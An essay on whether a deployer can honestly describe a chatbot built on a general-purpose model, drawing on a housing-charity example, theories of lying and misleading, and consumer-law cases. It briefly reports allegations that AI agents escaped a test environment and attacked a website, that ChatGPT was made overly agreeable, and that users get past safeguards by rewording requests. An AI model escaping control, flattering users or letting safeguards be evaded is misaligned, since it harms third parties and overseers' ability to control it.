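# Describing a General-Purpose AI Model Honestly in Plain Language

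## Why a general-purpose model is hard to describe

A general-purpose AI model is an AI model that people can put to many different tasks without anyone having built it for any one of them. The large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT are the familiar case: the same model will draft a letter, translate it, explain a clause in a contract and write a computer program. Some writers call such a model a foundation model. Training a leading one from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so most organisations rent access to somebody else's and build on top of it. The company that trains the model and supplies it to others is the provider. The organisation that puts something in front of the public is the deployer, and what the public uses is the product. (One company can be both, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT.)

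A deployer has to tell the public what its product does. This is harder for a product that runs on a general-purpose model than for most products, because nobody, including the provider, knows everything the model can do. It is unclear whether a short description in plain language can be honest.

A kettle is easier to describe than a general-purpose model because its makers decide beforehand what it will do. The engineers build it to boil 1.7 litres of water and then switch off, and the text on the box is more or less their specification without the tolerances. A kettle can also steam open an envelope, but nobody thinks the box is dishonest for leaving that out. A tax calculator is similar, since a programmer writes in the bands and rates, and it includes the Scottish ones only if someone has added them.

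Developers build a general-purpose model first and describe it afterwards, by investigating what it can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that drew on more than a hundred experts, explains how such models are trained. Developers run billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound through a network of simple calculating units, and whenever the output is wrong an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections between the units, called "weights". They then refine the model with more specialised examples and with rewards for the outputs that people prefer. Nobody writes in a rule about tenancy deposits, for example. If the finished model can explain one, that is because the training data included a lot of writing about deposits, and the developers find out how well it explains them by trying it.

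### From the provider's model to the charity's chatbot

Suppose a housing charity in England wants a chatbot that will help tenants at two in the morning, when its phone line is shut. It rents a model from a provider. A tenant cannot use a bare model: as the EU AI Act's *Recital 97* puts it, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, before it becomes an AI system. (The Act uses "provider" more widely than it is used here. It also covers a body that puts an AI system into service under its own name, which might well take in the charity.)

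So the charity adds instructions, usually called a system prompt, which go to the model with every question: "You are helping tenants in England. Keep it short. Send anyone facing eviction this week to the phone line." It connects data, in this case its own advice pages, so that the software can look up relevant passages and send them to the model with the tenant's question. It may add tools, which are other programs the model can use, such as a calendar for working out notice periods. It also sets up filters that block some questions before they reach the model and some answers before they reach the tenant.

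A model's training data can leave it with outdated information. Citizens Advice helped 2,335 people with "no fault" eviction notices in March alone, but private landlords in England could no longer issue them from 1 May 2026, according to the charity's *Top tips for private renters as Renters' Rights Act comes into force* (2026). A model whose training data end before that date will have learned from years of advice about notices that landlords can no longer issue.

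There is a literature on where the model ends and the product begins. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) defines the model narrowly, as the trained weights together with the architecture that determines how a computer applies them. This definition excludes the system prompt and the advice pages. Filters are harder to classify because some have trained weights of their own.

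A product's behavior can change even when the model inside it doesn't. *AI 현황 보고서(State of AI) 2026* (2026), a Korean summary of the investor Nathan Benaich's annual survey, reports that the model GLM-5.1 went from solving 52.5% of a set of 100 programming problems to solving 65.5% when its weights were frozen and only its tools, context and feedback changed. In September 2025, a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a companion app, of producing obscene material for profit. They had rented their model and argued that it could already produce explicit text. According to Sun and colleagues, the court looked instead at what the developers had added: altered system prompts, weakened safety constraints and a design that encouraged such conversations. One criminal case does not settle who is responsible for what, but it does make it hard for a deployer to treat the provider's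 description of the model as a description of the product.

### Where the public meets a description

A tenant might read about the chatbot in several places. The product page on the charity's website is for people deciding whether to try it. A notice beside the chat box is for people who are already typing, and it is often a disclaimer, a short general warning such as "AI can make mistakes". Lawyers write the terms of use and are probably also their most careful readers.

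The fourth document is the provider's model card or system card. The name doesn't reliably indicate what the card covers. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 and has published "system cards" from GPT-4 onward, as its products grew to include more than the model itself, while Google's "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro covers product-level safety filtering, as Sun and colleagues point out. A charity reading such a card has to work out whether the filters it describes come with the model the charity is renting or only with the provider's own app.

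These cards can be very long. Workroom Productions' *How do LLM Makers Assess their Models?* (2026) counted six pages of assessment in Anthropic's card for Claude 3.5, from June 2024, and more than 200 in its card for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026. Cards for models shared on the website Hugging Face are shorter. *Learning From the Best* (2026) examined 18 popular ones, which averaged about 1,100 words and mostly held what a practitioner needs to understand, try and cite the model. Twelve of them explicitly addressed intended use, limitations, risks or misuse, and the paper suggests that future studies treat such passages as a separate feature.

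None of this documentation is written for a tenant deciding what to do about a damp bedroom. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) recommends system cards to organisations that are considering adopting a system, because the cards set out which uses are out of scope and what the known weaknesses are. Specialists read the cards too. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research centre Simula, found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest results in that card, some of which depended on the company's internal test software or on settings unavailable to the public. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a format for reporting test results, includes a simpler view for non-technical readers, with three fixed fields: what a test measures, its main caveat and whom it is intended for. But that view was designed for regulators and others who have to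 make decisions about AI.

The tenant will see the product page. The charity's first draft of it reads, "Our assistant answers your questions about renting."

The sentence is an ordinary one. NZCCSS, a New Zealand social services body, introduced a chatbot called Rentbot in almost the same words, as a free digital assistant "to answer questions about renting". Housing Court Answers, a tenants' organisation in New York, went further when it launched its assistant Roxanne. The organisation's director promised renters "instant answers to all their rental repair questions", according to LawNext's *AI-Powered Tool Launches to Help New York Tenants Enforce Their Repair Rights* (2025), although the organisation also told tenants to keep using its phone hotline for more complex legal issues.

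The charity's seven-word description leaves unclear whether "answers" means "answers correctly" and whether "your questions" means all of them, including one about a houseboat mooring. The rented model will also very likely write a complaint to the landlord, translate the landlord's reply, or produce a limerick, unless the charity has found a way to stop it. Each of these is an undisclosed capability, an ability that the public description leaves out. An ability can be missing because the deployer does not know of it, or because someone has withheld it, blocked it or only just added it.

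### Uneven ability

If the adviser were human, a tenant could fill most of these gaps without help. Someone who can explain the grounds for possession can presumably also count the weeks between two dates. We make guesses like this about people all the time, and they are mostly right because people's abilities tend to be correlated.

Abilities are much less closely linked in general-purpose models, a pattern usually called "jagged". Bengio and colleagues report that some systems reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, while others did badly at counting the objects in a picture or lost track of a whole task because a website showed a pop-up advertisement. In one study they cite, models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States but only 12% of similar questions about Ethiopia. In another, models got worse at mathematics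 problems when researchers added irrelevant information to the wording. That result is worrying for a housing charity, because tenants' accounts of their problems consist largely of information that may or may not be relevant.

The evidence in the survey stops at December 2025, and models have improved quickly since, so any one of these failures may no longer occur. The charity still has to find out which weaknesses remain in the model it rents. It can't infer much about easy questions from success on hard ones, or about other languages from success in English. The survey cites an evaluation across 83 languages that found substantially lower performance in those with non-Latin scripts and in those with little written material online. Amharic falls into both groups, yet the description "answers your questions about renting" is also addressed to tenants who type in Amharic.

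### Whether "general-purpose" is itself misleading

If models are this uneven, the term "general purpose" may itself be part of the problem. Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, calls it a "greatly misleading marketing term". Rehak argues that a language model can be applied in every sector because it returns something for every prompt, but that judging whether a response is useful takes a lot of knowledge of the context, and many responses turn out to be platitudes or fabrications. Rehak accepts that these systems have a role in entertainment, artistic inspiration, help with programming and the mass production of spam, but considers this far from general purpose.

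The list looks too short today. It was arguably too short when Rehak made it, given the measurable gains in customer service, consulting and professional writing that Bengio and colleagues describe. The point about context has held up better. The charity's own advisers can tell a sound answer about deposits from a fluent wrong one, but a tenant who is asking because they don't know the answer usually can't.

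The term still has a use beyond marketing, because EU law uses it to determine which companies have a provider's duties. The legal definition requires that a model be "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", and the word "competently" partly answers Rehak's objection. Unfortunately, summaries can easily omit that word. *General-purpose AI models*, from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, quotes the definition in full but then summarizes it by saying that such models "can be deployed for various purposes", which is true of anything that returns something for every prompt. The European Commission's working test, as described in SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025), is whether training took more than 10²³ calculations and whether the model can generate language, images or video. That test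 is easy to administer, but it doesn't measure how good the output is.

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, offer the better defence of the term "general-purpose". They want researchers to stop testing models for "intelligence", which has no stable definition and doesn't predict performance on practical tasks, and instead measure generality, meaning how many tasks a model performs and how reliably. On this reading, calling a model "general-purpose" is a claim that someone could check, though not with any single test. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) argued that every dataset is limited and reflects its designers' choices, and that presenting any one of them as a measure of general ability is "dangerous and deceptive".

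So the term is defensible as a claim about breadth, but people can't use it to judge how well the model does a particular task. A tenant who learned that the chatbot ran on a general-purpose model still wouldn't know whether to trust its answers about deposits.

### The sceptical argument

The charity's difficulty can be turned into an argument that no wording will do:

1. A description is honest only if its author has grounds for it and it does not foreseeably leave readers with false beliefs.
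2. Readers take a plain description as an account of what the product can and cannot do.
3. No deployer knows that range.

Therefore no plain description is honest.

By the first premise, the draft sentence is dishonest, even if each answer the charity has checked was correct. The charity can foresee that tenants who read that the assistant answers their questions about renting will conclude that it deals with more or less any such question and does nothing else. Having tried only a few dozen questions, the charity has no grounds for suggesting that the assistant can deal with them all. It also has good reason to think that the assistant does other things.

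Adding detail may not help. If the charity lists twelve things the assistant can do, readers may assume it can't do anything else, and the charity has no more grounds for that limit than it had for the first one.

The first premise is stricter than a rule against lying, and perhaps stricter than consumer law. Someone might reject it for that reason alone, but a charity whose readers could lose their homes may not want to defend itself by saying that every word was literally true.

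The second premise is a claim about how people read, and it could be wrong. Nobody reads the box a kettle comes in as a full list of what a kettle can be used for. But people who buy kettles already know about kettles and can guess what else one can do. A tenant using the charity's chatbot for the first time may have little to go on except the sentence describing it.

A model's capability envelope is the full range of what it can do, including its limits. The limits are hard to establish. Bengio and colleagues note that results depend so heavily on the choice of prompts and test examples that it is difficult to show with confidence that a system *cannot* do something. An ability may fail to appear in a test only because the testers did not find the way to bring it out. Filters make the product's range narrower than the model's, but the survey also reports that users sometimes get past safeguards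 by rewording a request or breaking it into smaller steps.

Still, the conclusion follows only if the second and third premises are about the same range. If tenants take the draft as a complete account of what the chatbot can do, the charity needs to know the chatbot's full range, and it doesn't. If they take it only as a promise about common questions on renting in England, the charity needs to know only how the chatbot handles those questions, which it could test. A sceptic who makes the second premise more plausible by narrowing what readers infer must also narrow the third, and the narrower third premise may well be false.

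## Lying, misleading and legal deception

The first premise of the sceptical argument is that a description is honest only if its author has grounds for it and it does not foreseeably leave readers with false beliefs. Many people who never lie would fail that standard. Whether it is too strict depends on what honesty is. A sentence about a chatbot can go wrong in at least five ways that people tend not to distinguish.

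### True words and false impressions

If the charity writes, "A housing adviser checks every answer before you see it," knowing that no adviser does, it is lying, even if nobody believes the claim. The philosopher Jennifer Saul's *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012) defines lying roughly as saying what you believe to be false in a setting where you vouch for what you say, leaving aside irony, metaphor and slips of the tongue.

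Suppose the charity writes, "Our assistant's training data include thousands of pages of housing law." This is true, and the provider has confirmed it. A tenant who reads it will probably conclude that the assistant gives reliable legal advice, which doesn't follow. The same training data very likely include old leaflets and landlords' opinions from internet forums.

Paul Grice's "Logic and Conversation" (1975) explains how a reader gets from the words to the conclusion. People talking to each other assume some cooperation. They expect the other person to say enough for the purpose, have evidence for it, keep to the point and be clear. The tenant finds a remark about training data on a page meant to help people decide whether to use the chatbot. The remark doesn't help with that decision by itself, but the charity presumably included it for a reason, and the obvious reason is that the training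 makes the advice good. So the tenant takes the charity to mean that the advice is good. Grice called a meaning conveyed in this way an implicature. In his best-known example, a tutor's reference for a pupil applying for a philosophy job mentions only the pupil's good English and regular attendance, and the reader infers that the pupil is no good at philosophy.

A speaker can cancel an implicature without contradicting themselves. The sentence "Our assistant's training data include thousands of pages of housing law, but it often gets housing law wrong" would be unusual in marketing, but it is consistent. So the charity could have prevented the inference by adding a few words.

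Saul argues that misleading someone with true words is generally no better than lying to them, though many people feel that it is. In one of her examples, George wants to kill Frieda, who has a severe peanut allergy, and cooks her dinner in peanut oil. When Frieda asks whether there are peanuts in it, George replies that he didn't put any peanuts in. His answer is true, but it is hard to think better of him for that. Jonathan Adler, in "Lying, Deceiving, or Falsely Implicating" (1997), defends the common feeling by arguing that listeners bear some responsibility for the inferences they draw. This may be fair between equals, but it is less fair to a tenant, who has to draw inferences to make sense of the page and can't check them.

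A half-truth misleads with true words by leaving out a particular fact that would correct the false impression. Suppose the charity's advisers marked 50 of the assistant's answers about deposits and found 47 right, then marked 50 about eviction and found 29 right. Reporting only the deposit results on the page would be a half-truth, because the charity also has the eviction results on file. A half-truth differs from silence. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), a US Supreme Court case about securities, Justice Sotomayor illustrated the difference with a child who has eaten a whole cake. Saying nothing is a pure omission, while telling the parents about having had dessert is a half-truth.

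A false statement can also be an honest error. The charity goes through its advice pages and replaces the old ones, but it misses one that still explains "no fault" notices. It then writes, "Our assistant uses the rules in force since 1 May 2026." The sentence is false and will mislead people, but the charity believes it with decent reason. Saul points out that someone can mislead by accident but can't lie that way.

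The last variant reads, "Expert housing advice, whenever you need it." A volunteer copied it from a software supplier's brochure because it sounded good. The volunteer doesn't think it is false, but never considered whether it was true. Harry Frankfurt's *On Bullshit* (a 1986 essay, published as a book in 2005) uses the word for this indifference. A liar has to pay attention to the truth to avoid telling it, while a bullshitter ignores it and may be right by luck. Frankfurt thought bullshit was a greater enemy of truth than lying, and unavoidable when people have to talk about things they don't understand. A deployer is in a similar position when it has to describe a model that nobody fully understands, and the charity is probably in more danger of bullshitting than of lying.

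### How much an honest author must know

The premise requires an author to have "grounds", which is less than some philosophers would require but more than a famous judgment in English law requires.

Timothy Williamson, in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), argues that people should assert only what they know. "How do you know?" is a fair reply to almost any assertion, and there is something wrong with saying "It's raining, but I don't know that it is." Lotteries also support this rule. If you hold one ticket among ten million, I have excellent grounds for thinking that it lost, but you can reasonably complain if I tell you so before either of us has heard the result. A tenant might have a similar complaint on learning that the claim that a model "answers your questions about renting" was based only on good results on a few dozen test questions.

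The overlooked advice page is a problem for Williamson's rule that we should assert only what we know. The charity didn't know that its assistant used the current rules, because the assistant wasn't using them, but it seems wrong to call the charity dishonest. Williamson can reply that the charity broke the rule but had a good excuse. That is reasonable as an account of assertion, but it makes honesty closer to trying properly to follow the rule, and someone can do that without knowing that what they say is true.

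The House of Lords applied a much laxer standard in *Derry v Peek* (1889). The directors of a tramway company in Plymouth had told investors that it had the right to run steam trams. In fact it needed the consent of the Board of Trade, which the directors treated as a formality and the Board mostly refused. The Lords held that the directors had not committed fraud, because they honestly believed what they wrote. A false statement was fraud only if the person making it knew it was false, did not believe it, or made it recklessly, without caring whether it was true. The reckless kind is close to what Frankfurt later called bullshit. The best argument for this standard is that honesty is a trait of character, and a person can be careless or wrong without being dishonest.

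In "The Ethics of Belief" (1877), W. K. Clifford had already explained why sincerity is not enough. A shipowner has doubts about an old ship, talks himself out of them, sends it to sea full of emigrants and collects the insurance when it sinks. He sincerely believed that the ship was sound, but Clifford argued that he had no right to believe it on the evidence he had. Parliament seems to have taken a similar view of company directors. Its Directors Liability Act 1890 made them liable for untrue statements in a prospectus unless they had reasonable grounds for believing them.

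Grice also had reasonable grounds in mind when he included among his maxims in "Logic and Conversation" that you should not say things for which you lack adequate evidence. Readers need this standard because they rely on descriptions they can't check themselves. They don't need certainty, but an author's sincerity isn't enough. They need somebody to have done as much checking as the claim and the stakes call for. "Adequate" is vague, but this allows the standard to require less evidence for a limerick than for the date on which a tenant has to leave their home.

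The three standards differ less for a deployer that knows the limits of its evidence. The tramway directors could be sincere because they hadn't noticed the gap in their evidence. The charity knows about the gap in its own, so if it writes that the assistant "answers your questions about renting", and means all of them, it claims more than it believes and fails even on sincerity. It does know which questions it tried, who marked the answers, how many were right, and that it hasn't tried the rest. It must therefore claim no more than its testing supports and, where readers would otherwise assume more, tell them that it tested nothing further. It doesn't have to list everything the model can do, since nobody has such a list.

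The second half of the premise also needs correcting, because nearly every sentence will foreseeably leave someone with a false belief. Some visitor, for example, will read "questions about renting" and ask about hiring a van. If honesty meant preventing every such mistake, no public notice would be honest, and the sceptic's argument would have little to do with AI. A workable standard must therefore limit which readers and which beliefs count, and consumer lawyers have been working on such limits for decades.

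### Deception in American consumer law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, enforces section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive" business conduct. Its test for deception comes from a 1983 policy statement. According to a letter to the agency from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2026), the FTC can hold a company liable only if something the company said, left out or did was "likely to mislead" a reasonable consumer on a material point.

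"Likely to mislead" means that the FTC doesn't have to find anyone who was actually misled. It doesn't expect a reasonable consumer to read as carefully as a lawyer, and if a company aims its message at a particular group, the FTC considers a reasonable member of that group. For the charity, this might be someone facing eviction who is reading on a phone late at night. A claim is material if it is likely to affect what people do about the product. A false statement about which city the servers are in would probably not be material.

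The FTC and the courts judge a message by its net impression, meaning what a reasonable reader takes from the whole of it, including what it implies. In *FTC v. Cyberspace.com* (2006), a company had mailed people cheques for small amounts, with small print on the back explaining that anyone who cashed one was signing up for a monthly internet service. A federal appeals court found the mailing deceptive even though it contained all the necessary information. A bold "Expert housing advice" above a small "AI can make mistakes" has the same structure, although experiments would be needed to show how tenants actually read the two together.

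A company must also have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. In a 1972 decision about a sunburn remedy sold by Pfizer, the FTC listed the factors that determine how much evidence is enough: the kind of product and claim, the benefit if the claim is true, the harm if it is false, the cost of getting evidence, and what experts in the field would consider reasonable. These factors make the "adequate grounds" standard more specific. In the charity's case, a wrong answer about an eviction can lead to someone losing their home, and two advisers could mark a couple of hundred answers in perhaps a week.

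The legal test for deception doesn't require intent, and good faith is not a defence. A business that overlooked a page, as the charity did, could therefore be guilty of deception even if no one there was dishonest. A lie about where the servers are would be dishonest but probably not material, and so not deceptive in law. Bullshit is more likely to count as deception under this test than as lying under most definitions, because someone who never asked whether a claim was true won't have evidence for it on file.

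(The FTC has no general authority over genuine charities, let alone English ones. Its test is useful here as a yardstick.)

### What European law adds about silence

Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, a trader can mislead consumers even with factually correct information, if the overall presentation is likely to deceive the average consumer. This is close to the net impression rule, but Article 7, on misleading omissions, goes further than the American approach. A trader breaches it by omitting material information that the average consumer needs, in the context, to make an informed decision about a transaction, if the omission is likely to change that decision. Hiding the information, or giving it unclearly or too late, also counts as an omission. Courts consider the space available and what the trader did to provide the information elsewhere.

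The FTC took a narrower view of silence in *International Harvester* (1984). The company had sold tractors that could spray burning fuel at a driver who opened the tank while the engine was hot, and for years it did not adequately warn owners. The FTC held that the failure to warn was unfair but not deceptive. It reasoned that buyers may have mistaken ideas about an infinite number of facts, and that a seller who says nothing on a subject hasn't caused the mistake. Silence becomes deceptive when it turns something the seller did say into a half-truth, or when the product itself suggests something false.

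Most of a general-purpose model's capabilities seem harmless to leave undisclosed under either approach. A tenant deciding whether to ask the housing chatbot about damp doesn't need to know that it can also write poems. But suppose it will also answer questions about Scottish tenancies, which have different rules, and the charity has never checked those answers. Under the American analysis, the charity's silence is deceptive only if its page, or the nature of the product, leads a tenant in Glasgow to think the answers apply there. The European analysis starts from what that tenant needs to know, and it is hard to argue that they don't need to know the Scottish answers are unchecked.

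Article 7 doesn't mention what the trader knew. It would be strange to accuse a trader of omitting a fact that nobody has, but a deployer that hasn't tested something knows that it hasn't. If that would change what an average tenant does, leaving it out looks like a material omission. This is an inference from the wording, and a court might disagree.

Taking care does not necessarily protect a trader either. In *CHS Tour Services* (2013), the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian travel agency whose brochure advertised certain hotels as exclusive to it. The hotels had agreed to this in their contracts but broke the agreement. The court held that the brochure could still be a misleading practice, even if the agency had taken every reasonable care. A deployer that repeats a provider's assurance about a model is in roughly the same position as the agency.

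England now has its own version of these rules, in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. They bind traders dealing with consumers, so they may not cover a charity that gives free advice. But it would be odd for a housing charity to be less candid with tenants than a travel agent must be with customers.

With limits borrowed from the law, the sceptic's first premise could be that a description is honest only if its author believes it and has reasonable grounds for what a reasonable reader would take from it on matters that affect the reader's decision. This version no longer counts the visitor who wants to hire a van, and it allows for honest error. The author still needs grounds for what the description implies as well as for what it states, so the charity's draft may fail, depending on what reasonable tenants take from it.

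### An accuracy figure from someone else's test

The case closest to the charity's situation concerns Workado, an Arizona company that sold a tool for detecting text written by AI. Workado advertised the tool as 98.3% accurate on text from ChatGPT, Claude and other systems, and claimed that its training data included blog posts and Wikipedia entries. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado did not build, train or test the model. Students in Norway made it for an undergraduate thesis, using research abstracts written half by people and half by ChatGPT, and put it online for anyone to use.

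Workado used the 98.3% figure for all kinds of text, although the students had measured it only on academic text. The students had also published their worse results. On a mixture of non-academic human and AI text, which is what Workado's customers mostly had, the model's best accuracy was 74.5%, and it caught only 53.2% of the AI-written text.

The number was genuine, and Workado might have had no case to answer if it had written "98.3% accurate on research abstracts". The FTC didn't have to decide whether the claim was a lie, a half-truth or bullshit. In its single count, it alleged either that the claim was false or misleading, or that Workado lacked evidence for it when making it, and didn't mention anyone's state of mind.

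Even the FTC had difficulty describing the results plainly. Its April 2025 announcement contrasted the 98% claim with an "accuracy rate" of 53% on general content, and an official called the product no better than a coin toss. But 53.2% is the share of AI-written text that the model caught, while its accuracy, the share of all texts it classified correctly, was 74.5%. If half the texts in that test were written by people and both figures come from it, the model must have cleared about 96% of the human-written texts, whereas a coin toss would clear about half. That difference matters to a student worried about being falsely accused of cheating.

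Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and the FTC approved the final order 3–0 in August 2025. The FTC's *Decision and Order* bars the company from making claims about how well such a tool works unless it has "competent and reliable evidence", roughly tests or studies that qualified people carried out objectively using methods their profession accepts. Workado must have this evidence whenever it makes or repeats a claim. It must also keep records of why its test data suit the way customers are likely to use the product. Two advocacy groups asked the FTC to require independent testing as well, but it declined, saying the duty to have evidence was enough.

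The order binds only Workado, but deployers can learn from it. The charity can't use a provider's report of a high score on a law exam to support a claim about tenants' questions without some reason to think that the two are alike. A claim also needs to stay accurate for as long as it is online. If the provider swaps in a new version of the model, last year's marking may no longer support the claim on the charity's page.

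An earlier FTC case, against DoNotPay, was even closer to the charity's subject. DoNotPay had advertised a "robot lawyer", and the FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. Inside Privacy (2026), a blog by lawyers at Covington, cites the January 2025 order in the case as typical of the agency's earlier AI cases, most of which concerned inflated claims about what a product could do.

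Cox Media Group and two smaller firms sold a service called "Active Listening", which they said used AI to pick up conversations near people's smart devices and target advertisements accordingly. The FTC alleged in May 2026 that the service didn't listen to anything and that the companies were reselling email lists from data brokers at a large markup. The companies had also claimed that people had opted in to the listening by accepting the terms of service of various apps. The FTC rejected the argument that clicking through mandatory terms counts as opting in.

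The FTC (2026) made the orders final on 27 August, with payments totaling $930,000. The orders last for 20 years, according to *Cox Media Group faces 20 years of FTC oversight* (Rijo, 2026). The FTC had also charged the two smaller firms with supplying marketing materials and sales pitches that gave Cox the means to deceive its customers. So a supplier that writes misleading copy for a deployer can be liable for it, though nothing in the case suggests that this frees the deployer from liability.

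### The suits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), they allege that OpenAI misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety and did not adequately disclose known risks. They also allege that the company designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion, and that the chatbot can reinforce delusions and give dangerous medical advice. The states want changes to the product, penalties and damages. OpenAI said that "no system can be perfect" in a statement quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), and it points to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users.

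No court has ruled on these allegations. If they are correct, OpenAI told a half-truth by giving general assurances of safety without saying enough about particular dangers it knew of. Its reply that no system is perfect would then be true but somewhat beside the point, since the states complain about risks that they say the company already knew of. A deployer that doesn't know what its product may do is in a different position, but once the first complaints arrive it knows more, and an assurance it has already published may no longer be honest.

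In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over what the company had said about its own conduct. That July, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and attacked the website Hugging Face for about two and a half days. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI repeatedly gave the public misleading assurances that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments. It also alleges that the company "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped and has since admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

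Ignoring signs is morally quite different from missing them. If OpenAI ignored them, it had reason to doubt its own assurances. If it missed them, it may have believed those assurances, and the question is what grounds it had for telling people that its monitoring worked. The state doesn't have to settle this to win on deception, because California's unfair competition law requires it to show that the statements were likely to deceive the public, not that OpenAI meant them to.

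### The FTC's proposal on hidden steering

In all these cases, the authorities objected to a claim about a product or practice. In July 2026, the FTC published a draft policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems, which would extend the idea of deception to how companies shape what their models write. President Trump had told the FTC in a December 2025 executive order to address state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs".

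The FTC argues roughly that AI companies say their systems aim to be as accurate and objective as the technology permits, or imply it by selling a tool for answering questions. Consumers reasonably expect this, so on the FTC's view a company deceives them if it deliberately steers outputs towards another goal without telling anyone, even to comply with a state law. The FTC's main example is Colorado's law, under which AI companies can be liable for discriminatory outcomes. Inside Privacy notes that the FTC generally treats hallucinations, the false statements that models produce through technical limitations, as a lesser concern. A company could avoid liability by disclosing its objectives, but the disclosure would have to be prominent enough to change what consumers expect, so fine print would not be enough.

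The basic idea has some merit, because a purpose that readers don't know about can mislead them even when every statement is true. In its system prompt, the charity tells the model to help tenants. A tenant with a weak case might mistake an encouraging answer for a neutral account of the law, and so might a landlord who came across the page. The charity could address both problems by adding "We are on the tenant's side" to the page.

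But the proposal depends heavily on what consumers expect, and the FTC offers little evidence of that. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), three groups that campaign on free expression and technology, point out that the proposal cites no survey, study of consumer understanding or complaint data, although the FTC reminds companies in the same draft that they must have evidence for their claims. They add that the FTC's footnotes show developers advertising different aims. xAI sold its chatbot Grok as "truth-seeking", while Anthropic promised that Claude was "safe, accurate, and secure". The ACLU makes a related point about Colorado, that consumers may well expect an AI tool to comply with the law, including the law against discrimination. If so, unlawful output would surprise them.

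The three groups also argue that accuracy is a property of individual statements and makes no sense as a property of a whole language model. A model, like a search engine, selects from countless possible responses, and developers cannot make one useful without deciding what kinds of response to prefer, so there is no unsteered version underneath. This seems right for questions with no single correct answer. It is less convincing for questions about notice periods, where the charity can count how many answers are right.

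The constitutional objection may matter more in practice. The US Supreme Court has held that the First Amendment protects editorial choices about what to publish, and the critics say this covers a developer's choices about a model's outputs. They imagine the FTC telling newspapers to put accuracy above any "undisclosed ideological objective" or else print a warning on the front page. They accept that the government can sometimes require a company to disclose plain facts about a product, and a system prompt might qualify because the company would only have to show an existing document. But they don't think an announcement that the company has put ideology before accuracy is that kind of disclosure. Some people who are sympathetic to the policy's aims also object. In the R Street Institute's *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026), Spence Purnell and Adam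 Thierer share the FTC's worry about a patchwork of state AI laws, but argue that section 5 doesn't authorize it to police the content of algorithms' outputs.

The comment period closed on 31 July 2026, and the FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version since. Even a final version would only explain how the agency interprets section 5. It would not by itself create new duties, and it could not override Colorado's law. The FTC would still have to persuade a court of its interpretation in an actual case. The older rule about claims applies whether or not the FTC adopts the proposal, so a company that advertises unbiased answers needs evidence that they are unbiased.

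## What it means to say that a model can do something

A tenant who reads the charity's draft, "Our assistant answers your questions about renting", will conclude that the assistant can answer them, even though the draft doesn't use the word "can". The charity needs grounds for implying this, so it has to know what would count as being able to answer them. A model may explain one deposit dispute correctly by luck, or get the next one wrong only because the question was oddly phrased.

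The philosophers Harding and Sharadin give the fullest account of such claims in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024). People who design tests have started to use their account, and *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts their definition of a capability.

### Turning an ability into test questions

"Explains deposits" can be tested only after someone decides what to ask the model and what will count as success. Harding and Sharadin call each test item a query and the rule for judging the result a success condition. Their running example is a test of whether Kevin can tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. Each vase is a query, and Kevin succeeds if his verdict matches what the testers already know. For adding two-digit numbers, a query might be the pair 23 and 34, and the model succeeds if it outputs 57.

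Test queries should resemble those the model will receive in use. If the testers have only Yuan dynasty vases, they can apply Kevin's results to Ming vases only to the extent that the two kinds are alike. (Workado had this problem when it applied a figure from research abstracts to blog posts.) The charity, for example, should test the model on questions as tenants type them, spelling mistakes included.

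Success is harder to define for housing advice than for addition. An answer might state the law correctly but leave out the deadline for acting on it. The charity's advisers have to decide whether such an answer counts as a success before anyone can check the claim that the assistant can answer housing questions.

Testers have to put a query, such as the numbers 23 and 34, into words the model can process, such as "What is 23 + 34?" They also have to choose settings, such as how much randomness to allow in the output. Harding and Sharadin call the wording and settings the background conditions. For Kevin, the background conditions are the lighting, the time he gets with each vase, and whether he may pick it up.

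### Reliable success in some conditions

Evidence that a model can do something has to come from success across a range of queries, a requirement Harding and Sharadin call reliability. One right answer is not enough, because a model can produce it by chance. They imagine a model called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks each token (a word or part of a word) at random. There is a minute chance that UNIFORM will produce a perfect explanation of deposit protection, but nobody would say that it can explain deposit protection.

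A single failure is weak evidence that a model can't do something. A person who can spot forgeries may miss one in bad light and still have the ability. Cognitive scientists, following Noam Chomsky, distinguish competence, the underlying ability, from performance, its use on a given occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child who fails a test about other people's false beliefs because she doesn't understand the question. Similarly, a model may fail to give its answer in the required format even though it assigns the correct answer a higher probability than the alternatives. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) mentions more ordinary causes, such as ambiguous wording or marking software that can't read the answer, and therefore treats a capability as a stable pattern over groups of similar questions.

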